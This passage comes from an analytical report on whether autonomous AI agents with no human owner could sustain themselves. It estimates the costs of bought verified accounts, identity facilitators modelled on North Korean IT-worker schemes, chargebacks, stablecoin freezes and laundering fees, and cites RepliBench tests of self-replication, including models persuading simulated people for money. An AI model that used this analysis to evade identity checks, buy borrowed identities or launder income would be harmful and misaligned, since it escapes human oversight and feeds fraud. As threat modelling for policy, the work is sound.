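The claim does hold in a weaker form, since no identity check can guarantee that an ownerless agent will never run. Qu and colleagues point out that legal liability may not deter people who release agents anonymously out of ideology or malice. Someone could also relaunch an agent after every copy had stopped. Segerie noted that people could keep sharing a model's files, and that an agent might lie dormant on private computers, where it would have few expenses. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malware. In a coordinated operation against it in 2021, law enforcement agencies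 from eight countries seized servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. However, an agent that survives only because people keep relaunching it depends on those people much as an ordinary agent depends on its sponsor.

Qu and colleagues also argue that rare agents could matter, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. They recommend economic friction for fully automated participants, monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing resources, and tests that distinguish people from software. These measures make sense even if controls only reduce the number of agents, but they would be more useful if enough friction could push agents below the survival threshold.

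### Four quantities that divide the three views

The three views imply different figures for the cost of an account, the conversion fee, the compute premium, and the share of income an agent loses to bans, chargebacks and freezes.

| Quantity | Would favour the view that a wallet is enough | Would favour the choke-point view | Would favour the tax view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an account | Agents can earn and spend without one | Accounts are unavailable, or cost more than agents can earn with them | Facilitators supply accounts at a price agents can earn back |
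| Share of income lost | Close to zero for agents that hold stablecoin | Most income disappears before agents can spend it | A fairly steady share that a profitable agent can absorb |
| Conversion fee | Zero, because suppliers take the money agents earn | Nobody will convert the money, or the fee takes most of it | A stable percentage that leaves most of the money |
| Compute premium | Close to zero | No seller will serve the agent, or only at a price it cannot pay | A mark-up that fits within the agent's margin |

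The same finding can support different views for different agents. The agent in the earlier example, with $200 a week in revenue and $168 in computing costs, could pay a compute premium of up to 19% if it had no other extra costs. An agent that earned $2,000 a week on the same computing could pay almost twelve times the ordinary price. A 50% premium would therefore stop the less profitable agent but only raise the other's costs.

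Whether an agent can afford an account also depends on how long the account lasts. A $100 account that works for four weeks costs $25 a week, which the less profitable agent could just afford out of its $32 surplus. If the platform closed the account after one week, the agent would run at a loss.

When agents convert money or buy computing power, the amount available without identity checks matters as well as the price. Suppose that a few sellers rent out GPUs without identity checks at a 20% premium but have only a few hundred machines. Agents that rented those machines would only pay more, as the tax view holds, while agents that came too late would be unable to rent any, as the choke-point view holds.

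## What it costs to open an account that asks for identity

An ownerless agent needs accounts to sell its work outside x402, and the cost of opening one depends mainly on how much proof of identity the provider demands. The checks range from confirming an email address to examining who owns a company. Firms combine them as they see fit, and there is no common scale for ranking them.

Many forums and developer tools require only an email address to open an account. Social networks, messaging apps, online shops and ride-hailing services usually also ask for a phone number and text a code to it. These checks confirm only that the applicant controls an inbox or a number, which software can do too. They still stop an agent that has neither, as the anonymous log of August 2026 records.

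Payment services, cryptocurrency exchanges and the larger freelance platforms commonly ask for a passport, driving licence or other government document. A bank may also compare the applicant's details with a credit agency's records. Because a thief can present somebody else's document, many online banks and exchanges also ask for a live selfie, a photograph or short video taken on the spot, and compare it with the document. Some providers repeat the check months later, so the person who passed it has to remain available.

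Opening a business bank account, or an account for accepting card payments, requires company records. US banks generally have to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, plus one individual who controls it. FATF's standard likewise defines a company's beneficial owner as a natural person, so using a shell company does not remove the need for a human. Cloud companies vary in which of these checks they use.

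### What AI systems managed in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench* in April 2025 to test whether an AI agent has the skills to copy itself across the internet. The institute identified four abilities the agent would need: obtaining its own weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its access to the machines. It divided these into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks by one of its counts and 65 by another. The models worked in a closed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment processors where possible.

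Two of the families deal with accounts. In one, the model signs up with a simulated version of Amazon's cloud service, including the email and text-message steps. In the other, it has to pass a simple KYC check that requires an identity document and a matching selfie. The seven models the institute tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency. Some also persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the KYC task completely, and the institute concluded that they would face significant barriers in traditional finance "without human enablers".

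The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is generous for an identity check because a real provider may block an applicant after one or two failures.

The institute expected KYC scores to improve substantially because much better image generators had come out after its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute listed KYC checks among the skills it tracks but didn't score them separately, so the results don't show whether any model had passed them. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

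Models have become much more capable since April 2025, so their failures then don't show the limit of what they can do now. But passing this test would not guarantee a bank account. The simulated system was simple, and a bank that checks applicants against outside records could reject a convincing picture of a person who does not exist.

An agent's skill at passing identity checks has a limited effect on its costs, because people sell accounts that have already passed them. If a verified account costs $140, an agent that could pass the check unaided would save about $140 per account. Market prices are therefore more useful than measures of that skill for estimating costs.

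### Phone numbers for cents, verified people for over $100

Cambridge researchers track the price of text-message verifications, the cheaper end of the market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced their index, which gives daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The buyer gets a code that confirms a new account but doesn't prove who owns it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that prices in the year to July 2025 averaged $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification to get one.

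Identity rules for phone numbers can raise the price to 19 times the US level, as in Japan, and still leave it below five dollars. Buyers can also avoid the more expensive countries unless the platform shows where a number comes from. Average prices range from $0.08 for Meta and Shopify to $0.12 for Amazon, but reach $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the number's country.

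Supply seems to keep up with demand. Sellers hold millions of verifications in stock for the US and the UK. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, when the researchers think influence campaigns were buying accounts, the average price of an account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. These increases are small, but we can't tell exactly how flexible supply is without knowing how much demand grew. A ban can have a larger effect. After Russia outlawed registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, though they kept selling numbers from other countries.

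Accounts that have passed a document check cost far more. The best published price comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 governments on North Korea (the DPRK). A private company told the team that Ukrainian brokers charge an average of $120 to $160 for a package of accounts in a real person's name, including verified accounts on freelance and payment platforms and several unverified accounts elsewhere. The package costs about 500 times as much as an average US phone verification, but the comparison is rough because the package contains several accounts.

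The people whose names are on the accounts receive little of this money. Brokers' training material budgets $7 to $35 for a set of identity documents and recommends monthly payments after that so the owner will help if a platform checks again. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, brokers recruit people who urgently need income. Brokers have begun to look for identities in Poland and the US because the Ukrainian market is saturated. The tax view would predict this growth in supply.

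### The cost of replacing an account

The cost of an account depends on how often a purchase fails, as well as on its price and how long it lasts. The average weekly cost of keeping one working account is

w = p / (s × T) + m

- p is the price of one attempt to obtain an account.
- s is the share of attempts that succeed.
- T is the number of weeks that a working account lasts, on average.
- m is any weekly payment to the person whose identity it uses.

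The University of Cambridge researchers measured the success rate, s, by trying to verify US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts at the US average price of $0.26, each successful verification would cost $1.24 with the first seller and $0.29 with the second. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of running a model, unless the agent needs thousands of accounts.

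T matters much more for a $140 package. The following figures assume that every purchase succeeds and that the identity's owner wants no further payment. A package that lasts a year costs $2.70 a week, and one that lasts four weeks costs $35 a week. The earlier agent with $200 of weekly revenue has $32 a week to spare, so it needs the package to last about four and a half weeks to recover the price. An agent with $2,000 of weekly revenue and the same computing costs would recover it in about 13 hours.

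Neither calculation includes the value of an account's history. A freelancer with dozens of good reviews can charge more than a newcomer, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korean workers gain access to better-paid assignments this way. An agent that replaces a closed account gets a new name at the market price but starts without reviews, so its revenue may fall for some time even if the replacement arrives the same day.

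### What North Korean workers pay for other people's names

North Korea's IT workers are the closest human parallel to an ownerless agent. They sell programming and similar work over the internet, but they cannot safely use their own identities because of sanctions, including UN resolutions that forbid other countries to employ them. In early 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 1,000 to 2,000 of them were abroad, mostly in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. They probably earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024.

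Many of them depend on facilitators, some of whom also keep an employer's laptop at home so that the worker appears to be in the right country. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. US courts have published enough about several facilitators to compare their pay with the wages that passed through the scheme.

Christina Chapman of Arizona ran one of the largest of these operations. Her operation used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 309 US companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The judge ordered her to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reported was the amount she had charged the North Koreans. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, gives figures for Matthew Knoot in Tennessee and Erick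 Prince in New York. A month earlier, the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a larger group under Kejia Wang of New Jersey, with six facilitators in the US.

The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes the closest example of what an ownerless agent would need. Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let workers use their names to apply for jobs and open bank accounts.

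| Facilitators | Their pay | Wages or revenue | Share | Pay per employer | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $176,850 | over $17 million | about 1% | about $570 | October 2020 to October 2023 |
| Knoot | $15,100 | over $250,000 | up to 6% | up to $3,800 | July 2022 to August 2023 |
| Prince | $89,000 | over $943,069 | up to 9% | up to $1,400 | June 2020 to August 2024 |
| Wang and five others | nearly $700,000 | over $5 million | up to 14% | up to $7,000 | 2021 to October 2024 |
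| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | at least $59,347 | about $1.28 million | about 5% | not given | not given |

The shares are calculated from the published totals and could be too high or too low. Prosecutors count only the payments they can prove, so a facilitator may have received more. For Prince, the table includes the whole scheme's wages but omits the pay of his two alleged accomplices in the US and Mexico. The figures also leave out payments to brokers and money launderers, so they cover the cost of only one kind of helper.

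The three men's shares probably varied widely around the 5% average in the last row. The judge ordered them to forfeit $193,265, $409,876 and $681,926, a total of about $1.28 million, the same as the wages. If each sum represents the wages earned in that man's name, Travis kept at least 27%, Salazar about 1% and Phagnasay about half of one per cent. There seems to have been no going rate. Travis was a serving soldier with more to lose, so he may have charged a higher price, but the court figures don't show the reason.

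Japanese cases in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report show a similar spread. In 2025, police found that people who had provided their licence and account details kept about 10% of the payments. In a 2024 case, the suspects received about $400,000 for software development and sent about $300,000 abroad, leaving them about 25%. In 2020, another suspect passed work to a company linked to North Korea and kept about 70% of the sales. That suspect had found the customers and taken the orders, so the 70% was mostly a contractor's margin, not a fee for lending a name.

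A share of around 10% of revenue fits the tax view. The agent with $2,000 of weekly revenue could easily afford it. For the agent with $200, it would take $20 of the $32 weekly surplus, so a $140 package of accounts would have to last nearly 12 weeks to pay for itself.

Percentages may mislead at that scale, because a facilitator has to earn enough dollars to make the work worthwhile. Knoot received about $1,160 a month for hosting laptops, while the less profitable agent's total earnings are only about $870 a month. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, North Korean managers set a quota of at least $10,000 a month for each worker, so even a small share of a worker's wages is worth having. An agent with low revenue would need a facilitator who charged very little or served many agents at once. Chapman's charges came to about $72 a month for each stolen identity, which suggests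 how far volume can lower the price.

### How long the jobs lasted and how the schemes ended

Some jobs lasted for years. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a group of workers in Laos, one of whom freelanced for a European manufacturer from August 2022 to July 2023 and probably earned more than €200,000. Another worked for a US software company for eight months. Developers from the same group worked for a different US software company for eight years, until November 2024. In a fourth job, the worker's identity was accepted, but the job soon ended because the worker missed deadlines.

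The schemes in the table ran for one to four years. Prosecuted cases are a biased sample because they exclude facilitators who were never caught and workers whom employers rejected at the start. They still show that borrowed identities can last far longer than the 12 weeks the less profitable agent would need, though individual accounts in a scheme may have lasted much less time.

Schemes tend to fail for all their workers at once. Investigators searched Knoot's home in August 2023 and Chapman's that October, seizing more than 90 laptops from Chapman's. In October 2024 they searched eight places in the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The seizures cut off every worker who relied on those machines, however careful each had been.

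Oleksandr Didenko's business shows how many workers can depend on one facilitator. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, Didenko worked from Kyiv, selling and renting identities, and managed as many as 871 of them. The department seized the business's website in May 2024, and Polish police arrested Didenko. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that Didenko had supported at least 300 North Korean workers and that some soon lost their jobs at two or more US companies. An agent could limit this risk by spreading its accounts over several facilitators, but it would give up the low prices a large supplier can offer.

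Several rounds of prosecutions have not ended the practice. Greig (2026) reported in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the US had broken up dozens of laptop farms in Texas in October 2026. The same month, it sanctioned six workers who had together earned at least $750,000 since 2025, an average of at least $125,000 each. The FBI also warned that North Korea was offering small jobs, such as looking after a laptop, to Americans with money troubles.

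### What a state provides that an agent would lack

The workers have government support. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* describes the schemes as "government-run". Each team has a manager who makes sure its members have identity documents and payment accounts, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Experienced workers train new ones, and officials abroad move the money through banks and brokers they have used for years. In 2024 and 2025 the workers also set up at least two front companies in the US. The state can afford to lose money on a failed scheme and start another, but an agent that spent its last $140 on a bad account would stop running.

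A state can also hold facilitators to a bargain in ways that software cannot. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate whom Wang knew to be North Korean. Wang had a reason to pass the wages on because doing so could bring years of further business. An agent with one account and no reputation can offer little future business, so its facilitator would have less reason to hand over the balance. The facilitator's share in the court cases is therefore closer to the minimum such an agent would pay, because it excludes what dishonest facilitators would steal.

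An agent also has no body. Employers in the Travis case required video interviews, drug tests and fingerprints. AI-generated video might be enough for an interview, but a drug test needs a human, and whoever takes it is doing more than lending a name. Freelance platforms require less than companies hiring permanent staff, so they are probably a better guide to what an agent would face.

Other differences would favour the agent. North Korean workers may keep as little as 5% to 10% of what they earn. The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) reports the US Treasury's statement that North Korea itself took most of the wages. That money goes to what is effectively the workers' owner, so it isn't a transaction cost that an ownerless agent would face. Comparing the workers with willing freelancers is also misleading, because the Treasury Department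 and other US agencies warned in 2022 that North Korea had probably forced some of the workers into the job. An agent needs no guards or dormitory, and it can work all day and night.

Helping an AI agent also carries a different legal risk from helping North Korea, which breaks sanctions. American facilitators have received prison sentences of 12 to 108 months. If people charge extra for that risk, an agent with no link to a sanctioned state might pay less for help. But the discount may be small, since many facilitators seem not to have known whom they were working for, and some Ukrainian brokers describe their customers as "Chinese". Police also have a special reason to pursue North Korean money, and might put less effort into pursuing an agent that wrote blog posts under a borrowed name.

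### Payment schemes that tie agents to verified people

Companies are building ways for an agent to prove that it acts for someone. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, a user signs digital "mandates" that record what the agent may do. An intent mandate sets out what the user wants and on what conditions, and a cart mandate approves particular items at a particular price. A user who will be absent at the time of purchase can authorise the agent in advance by signing an intent mandate. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part. ChatGPT Wallet likewise records what a cardholder allowed.

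These records make an owned agent less risky to deal with. A shop that can prove the customer approved a purchase is better able to defend itself if the customer later denies approving it, and a bank has less reason to decline the payment. An ownerless agent gets neither benefit from a card system because it has no cardholder to sign.

An honest agent with no identifiable owner could also end up worse off than before, because signature schemes change which agents are left unsigned. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 equal-sized orders, each from a different agent. People own 950 of the agents, and 0.5% of those agents' orders are fraudulent. The other 50 agents have no identifiable owner, and 20% of their orders are fraudulent. The shop earns 5% on an honest order and loses the full price on a fraudulent one. If it cannot tell the agents apart, about 1.5% of all orders are fraudulent and it still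 makes about 3 cents per dollar, so it serves everyone. Once the owned agents carry signatures, the shop can see that it loses 16 cents per dollar on the rest, and it refuses them. The honest ownerless agents lose access along with the fraudulent ones, although their behaviour has not changed.

These numbers are invented. The effect would be weaker for sellers who take stablecoin, because they face no chargebacks, though they may still worry about abuse of their service or trouble with regulators. AP2 has an extension for paying through x402, but a signature from a cryptocurrency wallet identifies a person only if a bank, card network or other trusted firm has checked who controls the key. The gap between owned and ownerless agents will therefore depend on whether sellers insist on that check.

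Some identity schemes deliberately don't require a legal identity. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, gives an agent an entry in a public registry where customers can leave feedback. An ownerless agent could use the entry to build a reputation that it would keep even if a freelance platform closed its account. That reputation would help with customers who care only about past work, but it would not help the agent open an account at a bank that has to know its customer's name.

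A facilitator could also sign AP2 mandates for an ownerless agent, which could raise or lower the facilitator's fee. A signed mandate is evidence that the facilitator authorised a purchase, so the facilitator has a reason to charge more because it would be harder to claim ignorance later. But a mandate can also cap what the agent spends, so a person who would never hand over a bank account might agree to sign for purchases of up to $50.

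## What is lost to account bans, chargebacks and frozen funds

An agent with an account can still lose its income to account closures, chargebacks, payment holds and stablecoin freezes. The cost depends on how often these happen and how much money the agent has at the time.

### The expected loss from closed accounts

Suppose an agent has many accounts, and platforms close a fraction h of them each month. Each account holds, on average, m months of its own income. An account that earns Y dollars a month then holds m × Y dollars, and if the agent never recovers the balance of a closed account, it loses an average of h × m × Y dollars per account per month. Dividing by the income Y gives

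share of income lost ≈ h × m

If platforms close 20% of accounts a month and each closed account holds half a month's income, the agent loses 10% of its income. For the earlier agent, with $200 of weekly revenue and $168 of computing costs, that is $20 a week out of a $32 surplus. Accounts would last five months on average, so replacing a $140 package each time would cost about another $6 a week.

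An account that the agent empties once a month holds half a month's income on average. The agent can lower m, the average balance in months of income, by withdrawing more often, but it can't withdraw money until the platform releases it. If w is the wait before release and i is the interval between withdrawals, both in months, then m = w + i/2.

| Wait before release | Withdrawals | Months of income held (m) | Income lost if h is 20% |
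|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monthly | 0.5 | 10% |
| None | Weekly | 0.12 | 2.3% |
| None | Daily | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 21 days | Weekly | 0.81 | 16% |

Weekly withdrawals avoid most of the loss if the agent can take its money out immediately, but a three-week wait more than cancels the gain. The formula also assumes that closures are unrelated to the balance. If an unusually large payment prompts the platform to review an account, the account will tend to hold more than its average balance when the platform closes it.

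### How often firms close accounts

Ordinary customers face much lower closure rates than 20% a month. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, collected data from 34 banks and payment firms for the year to June 2023. Its *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) reports that the middle half of these firms closed between 1.0% and 6.9% of their business accounts, and between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal ones. Even 6.9% a year is about 0.6% a month. At that rate, a business with half a month's income in its account would expect to lose about 0.3% of its income, and only if the bank kept the money.

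These rates are rough, because some firms counted accounts while others counted customers. Many accounts were closed because they were dormant. The other common reasons were suspected financial crime and customers' failure to provide enough identity documents, and both would probably be problems for an ownerless agent. Payment firms, which an agent might find easier to join, closed a larger share of accounts than banks did.

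Closures over financial crime have also become far more common. UK banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly for this reason in 2024/25, up from 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). Neither set of FCA figures covers freelance marketplaces or cryptocurrency exchanges, where an agent might do much of its business, so the 20% rate is an assumption about accounts in borrowed names. It could be too high for an agent that attracts little attention and too low for one that runs scams.

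### Holds, reserves and the need for working capital

A processor can also delay payments to an account that stays open. PayPal can hold a payment for up to 180 days if it considers the seller risky or cannot verify the seller's identity, according to *Fund Holds and Payment Reserves (Up to 180 Days)* in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. Holds on new or risky sellers' payments can last up to 21 days, the wait in the last row of the table. PayPal can also keep a rolling reserve, withholding part of each payment and releasing it later. ConductAtlas gives PayPal's example of 10% for 90 days, but the terms allow up to 100% for up to 180 days.

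A seller cannot easily predict which of these it will face. PayPal's *What are holds, limitations and reserves?* says that PayPal has sole discretion over them and may use confidential criteria.

A hold hurts an agent even if the processor eventually pays in full, because the agent has to pay for its servers in the meantime. With a 10% reserve for 90 days, the agent with $200 of weekly revenue would have about $257 tied up once the reserve filled. It could still cover its costs, since its weekly surplus would fall from $32 to $12 until the first money came back. With a 100% reserve for 180 days, it would need $4,320 to cover computing until the first payment arrived. Saving that much from its normal surplus would take 135 weeks. A person in the same position might borrow or take another job, but few lenders would deal with an agent they cannot sue.

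Long holds also increase the risk of losing the money. At a 20% monthly closure rate, the h × m approximation fails for a 180-day hold because it gives a loss of more than 100% of income. The exact chance that a platform closes the account while a dollar is held for m months is 1 − (1 − h)^m, or about 73% for 180 days. An agent that could recover nothing from closed accounts would therefore lose almost three-quarters of its income.

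### When a customer reverses a payment to an agent

In a card sale, the customer's bank pays the seller's bank, which card networks call the acquirer. A processor often stands between the acquirer and the seller. Suppose an agent sells a report for $50 after spending $42 on computing, the same margin as before. A chargeback would go as follows:

1. The customer pays, and the processor credits $50 to the agent's account.
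2. Some weeks later, the customer tells the bank that the report never arrived or that somebody else used the card.
3. The bank takes the $50 back through the card network, and the processor deducts it from the agent's balance along with a dispute fee.
4. The agent can contest the claim with evidence such as delivery records. If it loses, it has spent $42 on computing for nothing.

The seller owes a reversed payment even if it has already spent the money. A PayPal clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Reversals Clause in Contracts* makes the seller liable for the full payment and related losses, and lets PayPal take the money from balances in other currencies. If the dispute fee were $15, the agent would lose $57 and need just over seven undisputed sales to make it back. It would break even if customers reversed 12% of its sales.

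The card networks set much lower limits for large sellers. Visa (2025) divides the total number of fraud reports and disputes on online and other remote purchases by the number of settled sales. In April 2026 it lowered the limit on this ratio from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, by the payment processor Checkout.com, lists Visa's charge for exceeding the limit.

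Mastercard's rules are harder to obtain, so the best public accounts come from banks, processors and firms that sell chargeback services. The thresholds below come from Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), and the fines from Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks*. Mastercard divides one month's chargebacks by the previous month's sales, according to PayPal's *Excessive Chargeback Program*.

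| Card network | Monthly threshold | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 1.5%, and at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes | $8 for each one |
| Mastercard | 1.5%, and at least 100 chargebacks | Fines from the second month, reaching $100,000 a month |
| Mastercard, higher tier | 3%, and at least 300 chargebacks | Fines from the second month, reaching $200,000 a month |

A small agent would never reach these numbers. An agent that takes in $200 a week at $50 a sale makes about 17 sales a month, and one with ten times the revenue makes only about 173. But a facilitator might run the sales of 100 of these larger agents through one account. If customers reversed 1.5% of the resulting 17,300 sales a month, the account would have about 260 chargebacks and exceed Mastercard's first threshold. A few dishonest agents could cause that many chargebacks and lose the account for all the others.

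Acquirers also have reason to drop risky sellers early. Visa starts penalising an acquirer when fraud reports and disputes reach 0.5% of sales across all its merchants. Visa charges the fees to the acquirer, which may pass them on to the merchants responsible, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

Mastercard has also had a programme for suspected scam merchants since 24 July 2026. According to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargebacks Knowledge Guide*, the acquirer has 72 hours to investigate and, if it confirms a scam, must close the merchant's account at once and add the merchant to MATCH, a shared list that acquirers check before accepting new customers. Merchants with less than six months of history face the strictest scrutiny, according to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship* (2026), and an agent whose accounts last five months on average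 would usually fall into this group. Refunds and chargebacks above 5% of sales can also prompt a review, although Chargebacks911 says this rule does not apply to most merchants.

### When a seller of computing power is the victim

Chargebacks also affect agents as buyers. Suppose someone uses a stolen card to rent $100 of GPU time that costs the provider $90 to supply. When the cardholder disputes the payment, the provider loses the $100 but has still spent the $90. With a $15 dispute fee, it loses $105 in total, which takes the profit from more than ten undisputed sales of the same size to recover.

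The provider then closes the buyer's account, which stops the server and may destroy any data on it. An agent that steals computing this way would avoid paying for GPUs, but its work would be interrupted often and it would need to find a new provider each time. Providers respond to the fraud by asking new customers for more identification or limiting what they can rent, which also makes it harder for honest agents without legal identity to rent servers.

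An agent could suffer the same interruption without stealing anything. If it rents servers on a facilitator's card and the two have a disagreement, the facilitator can dispute the charges. The provider would think the card had been used fraudulently and cut off the agent.

### Frozen stablecoins

Holding stablecoin removes the risk of chargebacks but exposes the agent to freezes by the issuer. Tether, which issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, can block an address from sending USDT. It can then delete the balance, and sometimes issues new tokens to victims or a government. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) found that the code gives the holder no warning and still lets a frozen address receive money. Customers had paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen. An agent that did not notice a freeze could keep working for money it could not spend.

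BlockSec calculated from blockchain records that Tether froze $1.26 billion at 4,163 addresses in 2025. Monthly figures in BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) add up to $1.66 billion for the first half of 2026. Almost a third of that came from two actions against state bodies, which froze $344 million linked to Iran's central bank and $182 million that *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) connects to Venezuela's state oil company.

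*Governments weighing crypto reserves target $75 billion pot* (Nicolle, 2025) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals held nearly $15 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Tether's freezes that year equalled about 8% of this, but about three-quarters of the $15 billion was bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. The freezes equalled about a third of the remainder, which was around $3.75 billion in ether and stablecoins. These comparisons are loose because they set a year of freezes against holdings at one moment. They also leave out another $60 billion in wallets that had received at least a tenth of their money from criminal sources.

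Most agents would hold far less than these sums, but a small balance does not protect them from a freeze. About 41% of the addresses that Tether froze in 2025 held less than $100, in many cases because the owner had already moved the money. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether may also freeze an address for its proximity to illicit money, without a police request. An honest agent that accepts payment from anyone cannot easily tell whether a customer's money was stolen.

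The risk seems lower with USDC, issued by the US company Circle. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counted $109 million in frozen USDC, compared with $3.29 billion in USDT. *StableAML* (2026) cites more than $1 billion in frozen USDC, over nine times AMLBot's figure. Bitquery found that Circle had blocked 808 addresses on Ethereum and Tether 3,068, which supports the view that Circle uses the power less.

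The expected-loss formula also applies to wallets, with h as the monthly chance of a freeze. An agent that spends its income within days has little to lose. If the monthly chance were 1%, an agent that kept six months' income in savings to survive a long hold would lose 6% of its income on average. Splitting the savings among several wallets makes the agent less likely to lose everything at once, but it reduces the average loss only if the smaller wallets are also less likely to be frozen.

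### Why an agent recovers less than a person

A person can often get the money back. In the UK, a customer who complains about a closed account should receive a final response within eight weeks, or sooner for some payment complaints. If still unhappy, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation or reopen the account. The FCA's list of those who can use the service includes natural persons acting for personal purposes, small businesses, charities and trustees, but software without an owner fits none of these categories.

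A facilitator whose name is on the account could complain instead. But the firm may ask where the money came from, and an honest answer would reveal that somebody else was using the account. Even if the complaint succeeded, the money would go to the facilitator.

Frozen stablecoin is hard for anyone to recover. BlockSec found that Tether had released only 3.6% of the addresses it froze in 2025 by the end of that year, after a median of 18 days. Bitquery included releases that took longer and found a median wait of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron, another blockchain. It argued that most of the 1,303 released addresses had been frozen by mistake, because only four had ever carried a criminal label. This is weak evidence, since at most 6% of the addresses still frozen on either blockchain had such a label.

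Bitquery found no appeal process published by Tether. BlockSec describes three ways to contest a freeze: petitioning Tether, suing, or claiming to be an innocent owner when the US government tries to confiscate the money. An agent without legal identity could only petition Tether.

If the holder of a closed account eventually recovers a share r of its balance, the expected loss becomes h × m × (1 − r). For example, if a person recovers 90% and an agent recovers nothing, and both face a 20% closure rate (h) with half a month's income in the account (m), the person's expected loss is 1% of income and the agent's is 10%.

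### The price of payments that nobody can reverse

An agent can avoid chargebacks by accepting only stablecoin, but then its customers cannot get their money back if it fails to deliver. A customer who would pay $50 by card for a report, but sees a 5% chance of receiving nothing, would pay at most $47.50 if the payment were final. An honest agent with a 1% dispute rate loses an average of about 65 cents per $50 card sale, including the dispute fee, so it would give up $2.50 to save 65 cents. With these illustrative figures, accepting only final payments costs the agent more than chargebacks do whenever customers see more than a 1.3% risk of being cheated.

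Dishonest sellers gain more than honest ones from payments that can't be reversed. If 30% of a seller's customers would reverse their card payments, taking stablecoin instead saves the seller $19.50 per sale. Customers who know this have reason to distrust any unknown seller that refuses cards, including an honest agent.

Distrust matters less for small purchases. A buyer who loses 5.5 cents on a useless answer can try another seller, and a smart contract can hold the payment for a larger job if software can check the result. An agent that sells reports or designs for $50 has neither advantage, so it may have to offer a discount or build a reputation before customers will pay it in stablecoin.

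## What criminals pay to turn illicit money into spendable money

Even if an agent's money escapes bans and freezes, sellers of computing power may not accept it. Somebody then has to convert it for a fee. Nobody has measured this fee for AI agents, but many human criminals pay professional launderers to solve a similar problem, and US court records contain some of the prices.

### Fees in US court cases

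Nazzari and Favarin (2026), in *Name Your Price*, collected the fees that professional launderers charged in 88 large US criminal cases from 2007 to 2024. The median fee was 8% of the money laundered. It was 7% for drug trafficking and for fraud, but 26% for cybercrime.

The cybercrime figure is the least certain. The preprint of *Name Your Price* had 90 cases, with a median fee of 9% overall and 25% for cybercrime. Only nine of those cases involved cybercrime, compared with 31 for drugs and 20 for fraud, so a few more could change the cybercrime median considerably.

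The difference between 7% and 26% matters because an agent that tricks people into sending it money could count as either a fraudster or a cybercriminal. The sample also consists of large operations that ended in court. As with facilitators, 8% of an agent's $200 is $16, which may be too little to interest a launderer, so small customers might have to pay a higher percentage or might find no launderer at all.

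### One step or a complete cycle

Ferwerda (2026) points out in *The money laundering market* that some fees cover a single laundering step and others a complete laundering cycle. In one case, drug dealers' cash was moved from Italy to Germany, where launderers deposited it as the profits of a car wash. Moving the cash to Germany legally counts as money laundering, but the money had no apparent legal origin until it was deposited. If a courier charged 7% for the journey and a lawyer charged 7% for the whole operation, a list of fees would not show the difference.

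When money passes through several launderers, their fees compound. If each of n launderers keeps a fraction f of what arrives, the total share lost is

1 − (1 − f)^n

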